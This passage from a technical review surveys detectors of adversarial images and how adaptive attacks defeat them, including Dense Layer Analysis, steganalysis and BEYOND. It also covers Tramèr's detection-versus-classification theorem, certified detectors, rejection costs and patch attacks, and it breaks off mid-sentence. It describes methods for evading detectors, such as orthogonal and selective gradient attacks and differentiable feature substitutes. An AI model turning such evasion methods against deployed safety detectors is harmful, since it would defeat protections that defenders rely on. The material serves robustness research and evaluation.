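In *DLA*, Sperl, Kao and colleagues (2019) look for signs of attack in a classifier's dense layers, where every unit is connected to every unit of the previous layer. They join the values from all these layers into one list and train a second network, the alarm model, to distinguish the lists produced by natural images from those produced by adversarial ones. The alarm model resembles Metzen and colleagues' detector. Sperl and colleagues recommend a separate alarm model for each known attack, but also tried training one on all of them.

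Sperl and colleagues report F1 scores, which combine the true positive rate with the share of flagged inputs that are adversarial. Each alarm model scored at least 0.975 on MNIST against the attack it was trained on, but only 0.73 to 0.86 on CIFAR-10, where the mean false positive rate was 22%. The alarm models could not detect natural images that the classifier misclassified. Sperl and colleagues take this as evidence that they had found a pattern specific to attacks. It also shows that a classifier can make mistakes without producing the pattern, and an attacker needs to cause a mistake of this kind.

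The paper's adaptive attack used Carlini and Wagner's published code for attacking a classifier and detector together. On MNIST, it succeeded 99% of the time, with perturbations 62% larger than without the detector. On CIFAR-10, it succeeded 84% of the time, and the mean L2 size of the perturbations rose from 0.14 to 5.06. The paper concluded that an attacker could not easily bypass the method.

The CIFAR-10 result seems to reflect a failed search for adversarial examples more than a strong detector. Bryniarski and colleagues attacked the designers' trained models with perturbations limited to an L-infinity size of 0.031, and therefore to an L2 size of about 1.7. Their attacks succeeded every time at a 5% false positive rate, and the designers confirmed the result.

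### The Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector

*Detecting Adversarial Examples from Sensitivity Inconsistency of Spatial-Transform Domain* (2021) starts from the idea that adversarial images tend to lie near sharply curved parts of the boundary between classes. If the boundary moves a little, an adversarial image should often change class, while a natural image should not.

To move the boundary, the designers build a second classifier, the dual. It has the same structure as the original but begins with a layer that applies a wavelet transform, which separates an image's coarse shapes from its fine detail, and reweights the parts. If fᵢ(x) and hᵢ(x) are the two classifiers' outputs for class i, the detector examines the list of differences

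fᵢ(x) − hᵢ(x), for every class i.

In an invented example with two classes, cat and dog, the original gives a natural cat image probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, and the dual gives it 0.93 and 0.07. The differences are only 0.02 and −0.02. For an altered cat image that the original classifies as a dog, the original gives 0.10 and 0.90, but the dual gives 0.70 and 0.30. The differences are now −0.60 and 0.60, so the detector flags the image.

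The lowest AUC the designers reported for any single attack was 0.95. But the detector has the same weakness as feature squeezing. If an image makes both classifiers equally confident in the wrong class, the differences are small again, and an attacker who has both networks can search for such an image directly.

### Detection by steganalysis

Steganography hides a message in an image by making tiny changes to its pixels, and steganalysis looks for traces of those changes. *Detection based Defense against Adversarial Examples from the Steganalysis Point of View* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) applies steganalysis to adversarial perturbations, which also disturb the relationship between neighbouring pixels.

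Suppose five neighbouring pixels have brightness levels of 100, 101, 103, 104 and 104. Subtracting each pixel from the one on its left gives −1, −2, −1 and 0. If an attack alternately raises and lowers the pixels by one level, the differences become 1, −4, 1 and −2. Each pixel has changed by only one level, but the brightness no longer varies smoothly from one pixel to the next.

The SPAM feature set describes such patterns statistically. For each of eight directions, it records how often each difference follows each possible pair of earlier differences, using only differences from −3 to 3. That gives 7 × 7 × 7 = 343 probabilities per direction. Averaging the horizontal and vertical directions together, and the diagonal ones together, leaves 686 features. A larger set, the Spatial Rich Model (SRM), has 34,671.

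Liu and colleagues also give more weight to the pixels an attack is likely to change. They estimate which pixels these are by attacking the input themselves, usually towards 100 different target classes. The final decision comes from an ensemble of simple linear classifiers, which they train separately for each kind of attack.

They tested the method on 40,000 ImageNet photographs, because smaller images contain too few pixels for reliable statistics. The table gives the share of attacks each version caught, with its false positive rate in brackets. The fast gradient sign attacks changed each pixel by up to 8 levels.

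| Features | Fast gradient sign | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|
| SPAM | 97.1% (2.9%) | 67.8% (30.4%) |
| SPAM, weighted | 98.1% (1.3%) | 83.0% (19.8%) |
| SRM | 99.0% (1.1%) | 90.9% (11.9%) |
| SRM, weighted | 99.4% (0.7%) | 93.4% (7.7%) |

Liu and colleagues didn't run any adaptive attacks. They argued that existing ones don't apply directly to the detector because it isn't a neural network, and they called attacking it an open problem.

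SPAM rounds the differences before counting them, so, like colour-depth reduction, it gives gradient descent no direction to follow. Bryniarski and colleagues built a differentiable substitute. To count how often a difference of about x follows one of about y, they find every place where this happens, add up the unrounded values of the later difference, and divide by x. If there are three such places and the later difference is 2 in each, the sum is 6, and dividing by 2 gives the correct count of 3. If one of those differences rises to 2.2, the result becomes 3.1. The result now changes with small changes in the pixels, so it has a gradient. The published formula fails when x is 0, so their code presumably handles that case separately.

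The designers' code was hard to use, so Bryniarski and colleagues wrote their own version. They replaced the ensemble of linear classifiers with a three-layer neural network trained on plain SPAM features. They argue that the ensemble isn't essential to the proposal and that the larger feature set brings only a marginal benefit. But in Liu and colleagues' tests, the larger set raised detection of Carlini-Wagner attacks from 68% to 91% and reduced false positives. The attack shows that SPAM features don't reliably reveal adversarial images, but Bryniarski and colleagues did not test it on the strongest version of the detector.

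### Results of the two attacks

All the attacks targeted a randomly chosen wrong class. The second column gives the success rate that Bryniarski and colleagues took from each original paper.

| Detector and attack | Original | SR@5, limit 0.01 | SR@50, limit 0.01 | SR@5, limit 0.031 | SR@50, limit 0.031 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense Layer Analysis, orthogonal | at most 13% | 37.4% | 16.3% | 100% | 71.8% |
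| Dense Layer Analysis, selective | | 83.0% | 44.1% | 100% | 86.5% |
| Sensitivity Inconsistency, orthogonal | at most 9% | 93.1% | 76.6% | 100% | 98.4% |
| Sensitivity Inconsistency, selective | | 91.1% | 49.1% | 100% | 88.6% |
| Steganalysis, orthogonal | 3% | 98.8% | 54% | 100% | 62% |

At the larger limit, none of the detectors stopped any attacks at a 5% false positive rate. The steganalysis detector's AUC was almost exactly 0.5, because the attack had trouble making images look less suspicious than unaltered ones. Bryniarski and colleagues ran only the orthogonal attack on this detector because it processes about one image per second.

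The simpler selective attack did better than the orthogonal attack against Dense Layer Analysis, with more than twice the success rate at the smaller perturbation limit. The orthogonal attack did as well or better in every setting against the Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector and the trapdoor detector. Bryniarski and colleagues don't explain the difference. A tester who runs only one of the two attacks may therefore overrate a detector.

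Later comparisons have quoted Dense Layer Analysis's result against the weaker of two attacks. *Be Your Own Neighborhood* (2022) lists its robust accuracy as 62.6% at the smaller perturbation limit and a 5% false positive rate. That is 100% minus the orthogonal attack's success rate, but the selective attack leaves only 17%. Yun and colleagues repeat the 62.6% figure.

### Detectors that rely on the conflict

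*Be Your Own Neighborhood* tries to use the conflict between the attacker's goals as a defense. Its detector, BEYOND, makes altered copies of the input, for example by rotating it or changing its colours, and passes them through a second network that learned its features without labels. The input passes only if enough copies get the label that the classifier gave the input and enough have features similar to the input's. According to the paper, meeting the label condition requires a large perturbation and meeting the similarity condition requires a small one, so the gradients cancel out.

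Against orthogonal projected gradient descent, at a 5% false positive rate, the system kept 88.4% robust accuracy at a perturbation limit of 0.01 but only 13.8% at the usual limit of 8/255. The conflict helped mainly against small perturbations.

Combining BEYOND with an adversarially trained classifier raised robust accuracy against the orthogonal attack to 94.5% at 8/255. This figure is probably too high. The paper also tested BEYOND with four adversarially trained classifiers against AutoAttack, which ignores the detector, and robust accuracy was only 81% to 84%. A good adaptive attack should do at least as well as AutoAttack. The orthogonal attack may have done worse because it aimed at a chosen class.

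Yun and colleagues compared the orthogonal attack with a weighted sum. Their detector reconstructs the classifier's inner layers from its last one and checks whether small changes to the image cause unusually large changes in the output. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation limit of 8/255.

| Attack | 5% false positives | 50% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal | 33.7% | 80.8% |
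| Weighted sum, λ = 0.25 | 23.4% | 74.8% |
| Weighted sum, λ = 0.5 | 22.6% | 73.0% |
| Weighted sum, λ = 1 | 20.7% | 68.5% |

Yun and colleagues found that the weighted sum was the stronger attack at every weight they tried, even though the goals conflicted strongly. They acknowledge that attacks with restarts or better optimization might do even better.

Bryniarski and colleagues warn against applying their method blindly. They say it is only one way to avoid perturbation waste and may be the wrong one for a future detector, so testers still have to adapt the attack to each detector's design.

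### Joint attacks in training and testing

Some designers train their detectors on joint attacks. *New Adversarial Image Detection Based on Sentiment Analysis* (2023) describes an attack that alternates between the classifier's loss and the detector's. The attack cut the detection rate to 50.7% after 20 steps against the detector. Five rounds of training on new attacks raised the rate to 95.7%. As with Metzen and colleagues' hardened detector, the higher rate measures resistance to the kind of attack used in training.

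*Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024) presents detector training as a game in which the attacker changes the image to fool the detector and the defender changes the detector's parameters to prevent this. The paper interprets a high final loss for the attacker as a failed attack. But the loss can also be high because the attack was badly optimized, so a high loss alone isn't evidence of robustness.

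The orthogonal method has also spread beyond images to malware detection. *PAD* (2023) lists it among three ways to fool a malware classifier while evading a detector of adversarial examples.

Many evaluations in 2026 still use a weighted sum of losses. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes a detector that compares the outputs of two models, one that locates objects in a scene and one that outlines them. An attack on both models at once reduced their accuracy scores to 0.12 and 0.37 out of 100, with a consistency of 0.34 between their outputs. When the attack was also optimized for consistency, the consistency rose to 0.52, and the accuracy scores were still only 1.2 and 2.7. The paper uses a weight to balance the losses, because the one with the larger scale may otherwise dominate the gradients.

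Other evaluations in 2026 leave the two losses unscaled. Zhou and colleagues subtract their detector's statistic from the classifier's loss, so the weight given to each goal depends on the natural scales of the two numbers. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues use both selective gradient descent and a weighted sum.

In one of their attacks on the verifier, Vashagh and Razavi-Far also separate the two goals. They first run AutoAttack to find images that fool the classifier, then refine these images using projected gradient descent that takes the detector into account. Carlini and Wagner likewise started their joint search with images that already fooled the classifier when they attacked kernel density in 2017.

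## Why detecting attacks is nearly as hard as classifying them

The attacks in the earlier sections broke particular detectors but don't rule out a better one. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2022) proves that anyone with a detector that works against perturbations of a given size can turn it into a classifier that works against perturbations half that size, though this classifier may be far too slow to run. Very robust classifiers have proved hard to build, so a claim of a very robust detector deserves suspicion even before anyone attacks it.

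### Robust risk with and without refusal

Tramèr treats the classifier and its detector as one system f, which outputs either a class or ⊥, meaning that it refuses the input. He defines three error rates for natural inputs x with true class y:

- The risk is the share of natural inputs for which f(x) ≠ y. Refusing a natural input counts as an error.
- The robust risk at distance ε applies to classifiers that never refuse. It is the share of natural inputs for which f(x′) ≠ y for at least one x′ within ε of x.
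- The robust risk with detection at distance ε is the share of natural inputs for which f(x) ≠ y, or for which f(x′) is neither y nor ⊥ for at least one x′ within ε of x.

Under the last definition, the system may refuse an altered image but must still classify the original correctly. Otherwise a system that refused everything would get a perfect score. Robust accuracy, with or without detection, is 1 minus the corresponding robust risk.

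### Turning a detector into a classifier

Suppose f has risk α, and robust risk with detection β at distance ε. Tramèr's theorem is that there is a classifier g, which never refuses, with risk at most α and robust risk at most β at distance ε/2. The classifier works as follows on an input x′:

1. Run f on x′. If f outputs a class, output that class.
2. If f refuses, search the images within ε/2 of x′ for an image u that f accepts, and output f(u).
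3. If there is no such image, output a random class.

To see why this works, take a natural image x that f handles correctly at distance ε, and let the attacker move it to x′, at most ε/2 away. If f accepts x′, its answer is right, because x′ is well within ε. If f refuses x′, the search is certain to find something, because x itself is within ε/2 of x′ and f accepts x. The search may find some other image u instead, but the triangle inequality limits how far u can be from x:

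d(x, u) ≤ d(x, x′) + d(x′, u) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε.

Within that distance, f either rejects an input or classifies it correctly. Since f accepted u, f(u) = y and g's output is correct. Therefore g can fail at distance ε/2 only on images where f fails at distance ε. On natural images, g returns the same label as f whenever f accepts the image, so g is at least as accurate as f.

Suppose images lie along a line, with a natural cat at 0 and ε = 8. The system f outputs "cat" between −3 and 3, refuses between 3 and 9, and outputs "dog" beyond 9. If the attacker moves the cat to 4, f refuses. The classifier g then searches from 0 to 8, where f either outputs "cat" or refuses, so g outputs "cat". If the attacker moves the cat to 6, g searches from 2 to 10 and may find a point at 9.5 where f outputs "dog", so the guarantee no longer holds.

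Error-correcting codes work on the same principle. Suppose a sender transmits 0 as the codeword 000 and 1 as the codeword 111. If noise flips one or two bits, the receiver can detect the error because the result is neither 000 nor 111. But choosing the nearest codeword recovers the original message only if one bit flipped. In general, a code that detects a given number of errors can correct half as many. In this analogy, natural images correspond to codewords and the adversarial perturbation corresponds to noise.

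### Turning a classifier into a detector

Tramèr also proves the converse. The proof builds a system f from a classifier g that has robust risk β at distance ε/2. The system runs g on x′, then searches within ε/2 of x′ for an image that g puts in a different class. If it finds one, it rejects x′. Otherwise, it outputs g's answer.

Suppose g is robust on a natural image x at distance ε/2. Then f accepts x and classifies it correctly. Suppose an attacker also finds an image x′ within ε of x that f accepts as some wrong class. Because f accepts x′, g must give that wrong class to every image within ε/2 of x′. But the midpoint between x and x′ is within ε/2 of both, so g misclassifies it, which contradicts g's robustness on x. The risk of f and its robust risk with detection at distance ε are therefore both at most β.

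Tramèr states this theorem for any measure of distance, but the proof needs a midpoint between two images. A midpoint always exists under the L2 and L-infinity norms, but it may not exist when distance is the number of changed pixels. If two images differ in one pixel, for example, no image is at distance one half from both.

Turning a detector into a classifier preserves accuracy on natural images, but the reverse conversion does not. The detector f rejects any natural image within ε/2 of a boundary between classes, so its accuracy on natural images is only as high as the robust accuracy of the classifier g.

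A certified classifier can carry out this second conversion quickly, though only approximately, because it comes with a method for proving that no perturbation within a limit changes its answer. The system flags an input whenever the proof fails. *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope* (Wong and Kolter, 2017) notes that such a system flags every adversarial example in the test set, but may also flag some natural images. For MNIST, Wong and Kolter trained a classifier with a proven error rate below 5.8% against L-infinity perturbations of up to 0.1.

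### What the conversion loses and keeps

Neither conversion preserves computational efficiency. When f is a neural network, no efficient method is known for finding an accepted image within ε/2. Gradient descent may miss an accepted image, and checking every image would take far too long.

Neither conversion changes the amount of training data, because both leave the trained network alone and change only how inputs are processed. This matters because a lack of data seems to limit robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power. Tramèr cites a 2018 proof by Schmidt and colleagues that, for one artificial task, a more robust classifier needs more data however much computation is available. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training already reaches 100% robust accuracy on the training images, so the remaining problem is generalizing to new ones.

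Some known limits on robust classifiers therefore apply to detectors too. Tsipras and colleagues showed in 2019 that, for certain tasks, any classifier with high accuracy on natural inputs must have a high robust risk at some distance ε. A detector with the same accuracy must then have an equally high robust risk with detection at distance 2ε. (Tramèr's paper has ε/2, but 2ε follows from his theorem.) Results that depend on computing time don't carry over. Other researchers have built artificial tasks for which a robust classifier is possible in principle but computationally infeasible to find, and the theorem doesn't rule out an efficient detector for those tasks.

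### A check on published claims

Tramèr uses the theorem to judge whether a detector's reported results are plausible. He compares two hypothetical defenses for CIFAR-10. Defense A is a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at an L-infinity limit of 4/255. Defense B can refuse inputs, and its robust accuracy with detection is 90% at 8/255. Most researchers would doubt defense A, because the best real classifier at the time had about 79% robust accuracy at 4/255 without extra training data. Defense B is harder to judge, but the theorem shows that it could be converted into a slow version of defense A.

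To apply this check to real detectors, Tramèr had to convert their published results into robust accuracy with detection. The system can fail on an image in three ways: by misclassifying the natural image, by flagging the natural image, or by missing an attack on it. The share of images with at least one of these failures is at most the sum of the three rates, so

robust accuracy with detection ≥ 1 − (clean error + false negative rate + false positive rate),

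where the clean error is the classifier's error rate on natural images and the false negative rate is the share of attacks the detector misses. The sum counts an image twice if the system fails on it in two ways, so the designers' results may imply an even higher accuracy. The formula also takes the attacks they tried as the worst possible ones.

For example, Raghuram and colleagues' detector, which checks the labels of nearest neighbours in several layers, had a clean error of 5% on CIFAR-10. Against adaptive attacks with L2 perturbations of up to 4, it missed at most 19% of attacks while flagging at most 20% of natural images. The implied accuracy is

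1 − (5% + 19% + 20%) = 56%.

The theorem then implies that a slow classifier with 56% robust accuracy exists at an L2 size of 2. The best classifier Tramèr knew of at that size had 10%, so he concluded that a stronger attack could probably break the detector. The MNIST results were even less plausible because the perturbations could be as large as 8.9, more than the average distance between a digit and the nearest digit of another class. An attacker can then usually submit a natural image of a different digit, which no detector could recognize as an attack.

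### Fourteen detectors

Tramèr repeated the calculation for 14 published detectors. Most appear in earlier sections, but the table also includes detectors by Miller and colleagues, Ma and Liu, and Jha and colleagues, all from 2019. The last column gives the accuracy of the best classifier available to him at half the size limit.

| Dataset | Detector | Limit ε | Accuracy with detection at ε | Best classifier at ε/2 |
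|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Grosse and colleagues | L-infinity 0.5 | 98% | 94% |
| MNIST | Ma and colleagues (LID) | L2 4.2 | 99% | 72% |
| MNIST | Raghuram and colleagues | L2 8.9 | 74% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Yin and colleagues | L2 1.7 | 90% | 66% |
| CIFAR-10 | Feinman and colleagues | L2 2.7 | 43% | 36% |
| CIFAR-10 | Miller and colleagues | L2 2.9 | 75% | 30% |
| CIFAR-10 | Raghuram and colleagues | L2 4.0 | 56% | 10% |
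| CIFAR-10 | Ma and Liu | L-infinity 4/255 | 96% | 85% |
| CIFAR-10 | Roth and colleagues | L-infinity 8/255 | 66% | 79% |
| CIFAR-10 | Lee and colleagues | L-infinity 20/255 | 81% | 59% |
| CIFAR-10 | Li and colleagues | L-infinity 26/255 | 80% | 44% |
| ImageNet | Xu and colleagues | L2 1.0 | 67% | 54% |
| ImageNet | Ma and Liu | L-infinity 2/255 | 68% | 55% |
| ImageNet | Jha and colleagues | L-infinity 2/255 | 30% | 55% |
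| ImageNet | Hendrycks and Gimpel | L-infinity 10/255 | 76% | 30% |
| ImageNet | Yu and colleagues | L-infinity 26/255 | 7% | 5% |

Twelve of the fourteen detectors implied a classifier better than any that existed. The exceptions were Roth and colleagues' noise detector and the one by Jha and colleagues. Tramèr describes the twelve implied classifiers as far beyond the state of the art. That fits most of them, but the one implied by Yu and colleagues' detector is ahead by only two percentage points. He also chose detectors partly because their results were easy to convert (an AUC alone doesn't give a useful bound), so they aren't a random sample.

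None of the designers had claimed a breakthrough in robust classification. Tramèr's main explanation is that most had tested only fixed attacks and assumed the results held for every attack. Others had tried adaptive attacks that were probably too weak.

Passing the check doesn't show that a detector works. Roth and colleagues' detector passed even though other researchers had already cut its detection rate to 0%. The outcome also depends on which of a paper's results go into the formula. With the results of Roth and colleagues' adaptive attack on their most accurate classifier, the formula gives about 63%, close to Tramèr's figure. With their results for ordinary attacks, it gives about 95%, which would have failed the check easily.

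### The same comparison with newer classifiers

Robust classifiers have improved since 2022, so some of these gaps may have closed. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collects results from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests robust classifiers with AutoAttack. The best robust accuracies there are 75.28% on CIFAR-10 at an L-infinity limit of 8/255 and 87.28% at an L2 limit of 0.5, and 62.12% on ImageNet at an L-infinity limit of 4/255. The newest models on the leaderboard date from 2024. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports similar figures for CIFAR-10, 74.97% and 86.06%.

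These limits don't match the sizes in Tramèr's table, but a classifier's robust accuracy can't rise as the limit grows. The comparison therefore still holds for the four detectors whose implied classifiers beat the current best even at a larger perturbation size.

| Detector | Implied classifier | Best on the leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 90% at L2 0.85 | 87.3% at L2 0.5 |
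| Lee and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 81% at 10/255 | 75.3% at 8/255 |
| Li and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 80% at 13/255 | 75.3% at 8/255 |
| Hendrycks and Gimpel, ImageNet | 76% at 5/255 | 62.1% at 4/255 |

Raghuram and colleagues' MNIST result also remains implausible, because better classifiers can't help when the attacker is allowed to turn one digit into another. On CIFAR-10, their result and that of Miller and colleagues were both more than 40 points ahead of the best classifiers of the time. That is a large gap for later classifiers to close, although the leaderboard has no figures for those perturbation sizes.

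Other comparisons are probably less convincing now. Ma and Liu's ImageNet detector implies a classifier with 68% robust accuracy against perturbations of 1/255. The best ImageNet classifier has 78.8% accuracy on natural images and 62.1% at 4/255, so its accuracy at 1/255 lies between those figures and may well exceed 68%. The seven-point lead implied by Feinman and colleagues' detector on CIFAR-10 may have disappeared too.

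The claim for Ma and Liu's CIFAR-10 detector, which implies 96% robust accuracy at 2/255, is harder to settle. An L-infinity change of that size has an L2 norm of at most 0.43 on a CIFAR-10 image, so the classifier with 87.3% robust accuracy at L2 0.5 must be at least that accurate here. Wu and colleagues' L2 network has 97.0% accuracy on natural images, so it could reach 96% only if attacks lowered its accuracy by no more than one percentage point.

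### Certified detectors

Certified defenses provide a cleaner test because no future attack can lower their proven accuracy. Tramèr compared a certified classifier from Zhang and colleagues (2020) with the certified detector in *Provably Robust Classification of Adversarial Examples with Detection* (Sheikholeslami, Lotfi and Kolter, 2021). Both use CIFAR-10 and the L-infinity norm.

| Detector's limit | Certified accuracy with detection | Classifier's limit | Certified accuracy |
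|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 37% | 4/255 | 39% |
| 16/255 | 32% | 8/255 | 33% |

The accuracies agree to within two points when the detector's limit is twice the classifier's, as the theorem would suggest. (Sheikholeslami and colleagues' own error rate of 63.63% gives 36.4% for the first entry.) Tramèr warns that the theorem means less for certification, because unlimited computation helps there. Given enough time, anyone could certify a classifier's answer by checking every image within the limit.

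Sheikholeslami and colleagues' detector is an extra class, a, in the classifier, like the one Grosse and colleagues used in 2017. The difference is that they prove what happens under attack. The system is safe on an image of class y if, for every wrong class k,

the minimum, over all x′ within ε, of max( Z(x′)_y − Z(x′)ₖ, Z(x′)ₐ − Z(x′)ₖ ) ≥ 0.

In other words, for every possible perturbation, either the true class or the refusal class scores at least as high as k. Finding this minimum exactly is impractical for a large network, so the proof uses a lower bound from interval bound propagation. This method starts with the range of values each pixel can take and calculates the range of every unit, layer by layer. Suppose a unit computes 2p − 3q, where p lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and q between 0.1 and 0.3. The middle of its range is 2 × 0.5 − 3 × 0.2 = 0.4, and it can vary by 2 × 0.1 + 3 × 0.1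 = 0.5 either way, so the range is −0.1 to 0.9. The ranges are often wider than necessary because the method ignores how the units' values depend on one another. The proof can therefore fail for a safe image, but any proof that succeeds is valid.

Handling the maximum in the condition takes one more step. Suppose that across the possible perturbations, the true class's lead over k falls steadily from 3 to −2 while the refusal class's lead rises from −1 to 4. Each lead is sometimes negative, so neither alone guarantees safety. But their average is always 1, and the larger of two numbers is never below their average, so the image is safe. The same holds for any weighted average, and the method optimizes the weights to get the best bound.

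Baharlouei, Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes*, describe how the training combines three losses:

- the worst-case loss on the true class, as in adversarial training;
- the worst case of whichever is smaller, the loss on the true class or the loss on the refusal class;
- the ordinary loss on natural images.

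The weights on these losses set the tradeoff between natural accuracy and certified accuracy. Sheikholeslami and colleagues report high error rates on natural CIFAR-10 images, 55.6% for the 8/255 system and 66.4% for the 16/255 system. The 16/255 system classifies only about a third of natural images correctly, though it can protect nearly all of those.

Baharlouei and colleagues use several refusal classes instead of one, because a single class may not capture every kind of adversarial image. Training at first left most of the new classes unused, so they added a penalty for classes that contribute too little. They report that this raised certified accuracy by more than 5% on CIFAR-10 and 2% on MNIST over a single refusal class. The close match Tramèr found between detectors and classifiers therefore reflects results at one point in time, and it can change as either improves.

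### Computation and patches

Tramèr's argument against the twelve detectors assumes that extra computation at test time wouldn't make classifiers much more robust. If it would, a good detector could exist without implying anything surprising. He acknowledges that the question is open, but supports his assumption by noting that nobody has yet found a way to use such computation and that human vision is presumably both robust and efficient. The theorem is therefore a reason to treat a detector's claims as extraordinary, but proving them false still requires an attack.

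The proof also requires a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, and the size of an adversarial patch doesn't obey it. A patch attack changes one small region of an image as much as the attacker likes. If one patch turns image x into x′ and a patch in another corner turns x′ into u, then x and u differ in two separate regions, and no single small patch can turn x into u. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to patch detectors, some of which have their own proofs of robustness.

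### Predicting which answers are wrong

Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) respond to an early version of Tramèr's argument in *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart*. They point out that an adversarially trained classifier gets many attacked images right, so a detector should reject the inputs that the classifier gets wrong, whether or not anyone altered them. At the time, the best of these classifiers reached only about 67% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.

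The method compares the classifier's confidence, which is the probability it gives to its chosen class, with its true confidence, which is the probability it gives to the correct class. If the classifier is 70% confident in "dog" and the image shows a dog, the true confidence is also 70%. If the image shows a cat, the true confidence is at most 30%. So among inputs with a confidence above 50%, true confidence perfectly separates right answers from wrong ones.

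In one test, an adversarially trained classifier got 53.6% of attacked images right. Refusing inputs with low confidence raised its accuracy on the rest to 57.2%, while refusing those with low true confidence raised it to 88.8%. Both thresholds refused at most 5% of correctly classified inputs. But computing true confidence requires the correct label, which the system doesn't have, so Pang and colleagues estimate it as

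rectified confidence = confidence × A(x),

where A is a small network trained to predict the ratio of true confidence to confidence. They prove that if A is accurate to within ξ/2 and the confidence is above 1/(2 − ξ), then rectified confidence is above ½ for every right answer and below ½ for every wrong one. With ξ = 0.1, the confidence must exceed about 53%. The guarantee fails wherever A is less accurate than that, and an attacker can search for such images.

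Pang and colleagues argue that training A may be easier than training a robust classifier. They show that learning A to within ξ/2 can be recast as a classification task with up to 2/ξ classes. For ξ = 0.1 that gives 20 classes, and they expect the task to be harder than CIFAR-10 but easier than a similar dataset with 100 classes. This estimate is for ordinary inputs, however. They say a defender would have to train a certified classifier to make A accurate on every perturbed image, which brings back the difficulty that Tramèr described.

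The measured gains were small. Under attacks on the classifier alone at 8/255, accuracy on accepted inputs was 58.2% with rectified confidence and 57.3% with ordinary confidence. Rectified confidence also outperformed the other detectors under five adaptive attacks.

### When refusals have a cost

Tramèr's definition lets a system refuse any altered image without counting it as an error, however small the change. Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023) object in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* that refusals can cause practical problems. For example, a self-driving car that refuses a slightly altered speed-limit sign may need a person to intervene.

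On MNIST, Stutz and colleagues' confidence-calibrated classifier refused only 1.8% of natural images and had 75.5% robust accuracy with detection at an L-infinity limit of 0.4. But an attacker could make it refuse 99.3% of test images by changing each pixel by no more than 0.02.

Chen and colleagues therefore charge for refusals, and charge more when the perturbation is smaller. For a perturbation of size r, they use two kinds of charge:

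- a step, which is 1 if r ≤ α₀ε and 0 otherwise;
- a ramp, (1 − r/ε)^t, which falls from 1 for a natural image to 0 at the limit.

An accepted wrong answer always has a loss of 1. The total robust loss is the average, over natural images, of the highest loss an attacker can cause. With α₀ = 0, a refusal adds to the loss only if the image is natural, which matches Tramèr's definition. With α₀ = 1, refusing any image within the perturbation limit counts as an error.

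They also generalize Tramèr's converse, for tasks with two classes. Take a classifier and refuse every input within δε of its boundary. If refusals count as errors for perturbations up to αε, the new system's error is at most the classifier's robust risk at distance

ε′ = max( (α + δ)ε, (1 − δ)ε ).

Setting α = 0 and δ = ½ gives ε/2, as in Tramèr's theorem. For other values of α, the best choice of δ is (1 − α)/2, which gives ε′ = (1 + α)ε/2. If refusals count as errors except for perturbations above half the limit, the classifier must be robust at three quarters of the limit instead of half. If refusals always count as errors, refusing has no advantage under this guarantee.

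Their defense approximates this design. It runs projected gradient descent on each input within a small radius, 0.0055 on CIFAR-10, and refuses to answer if the predicted class changes. To test it, they combined attacks that cause refusals with attacks that produce a wrong answer the system accepts. The table gives the total robust loss on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, where lower is better. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training. Each system refused about 5% of correctly classified natural images.

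| System | Only refusals of natural images cost (α₀ = 0) | Refusals up to a tenth of the limit also cost (α₀ = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES, refusing low confidence | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Stutz and colleagues | 0.723 | 1.000 |
| TRADES, refusing inconsistent answers | 0.429 | 0.429 |

The consistency check reduced the loss by about seven points, and penalizing refusals of slightly perturbed inputs made no difference. Stutz and colleagues' system did badly even without that penalty. Chen and colleagues attribute this poor result to using stronger attacks than the original paper did.

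Refusal helped most against perturbations larger than those used in training. On MNIST, with perturbations of size 0.3 in training and 0.4 in the attacks, adversarially trained classifiers that refused low-confidence inputs failed on every image. With the consistency check and α₀ = 0, the loss was 0.096. But when the attacks stayed at 0.3 and a ramp with t = 2 also penalized refusing larger perturbations, the check did worse than a confidence threshold, with a loss of 0.130 against 0.075. The designers measured these losses with their own attacks, and a better attack might defeat the short gradient search that the check relies on.

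## Detecting adversarial patches

A patch attack changes one small region of an image and leaves everything else alone. Inside the region the attacker can set the pixels to any values, so people can usually see the change. But the attacker can also print the patch and stick it on a real object such as a road sign, which is hardly possible with a faint perturbation of every pixel. The altered image is

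x′ = (1 − p) ⊙ x + p ⊙ x″,

where p is 1 inside the region and 0 elsewhere, x″ supplies the new pixels, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. The attacker normally chooses where the region goes. The threat model limits only its size, often to a square covering about 2% of the image.

An adversarial patch can fool a classifier while covering only a small part of the image. In 2017, Brown and colleagues designed a patch that works on almost any image by optimizing it over many images, positions, sizes and rotations at once. *On Visible Adversarial Perturbations & Digital Watermarking* (Hayes, 2018) reports that this patch covered 10% of the image and made classifiers output the chosen class for over 90% of images. *LaVAN* (Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg, 2018) needed only 2% of the pixels, none of them on the main object. *Minority Reports Defense* (McCoyd, Park and colleagues, 2020) tried every position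 for each patch size on MNIST, and could turn 19% of digits into a chosen wrong class with a 4-by-4 patch, 45% with a 6-by-6 and 80% with an 8-by-8.

Confining the change to one region helps the defender, who can remove the whole attack by covering the patch. Removing a perturbation of every pixel this way would mean covering the whole image. A computer can also check every position the patch could occupy, since a 5-by-5 patch fits into a 32-by-32 image in only 28 × 28 = 784 positions. Tramèr's theorem doesn't apply to patches either, because patch size is not a true distance.

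### Searching for the patch

The first defenses tried to remove the patch instead of rejecting the image, but they still had to detect where the patch was.

Hayes used a saliency map, which shows how strongly each pixel influences the classifier's answer. In natural images the influential pixels are scattered, but a patch has to outweigh the rest of the image by itself, so they cluster tightly around it. The defense works as follows:

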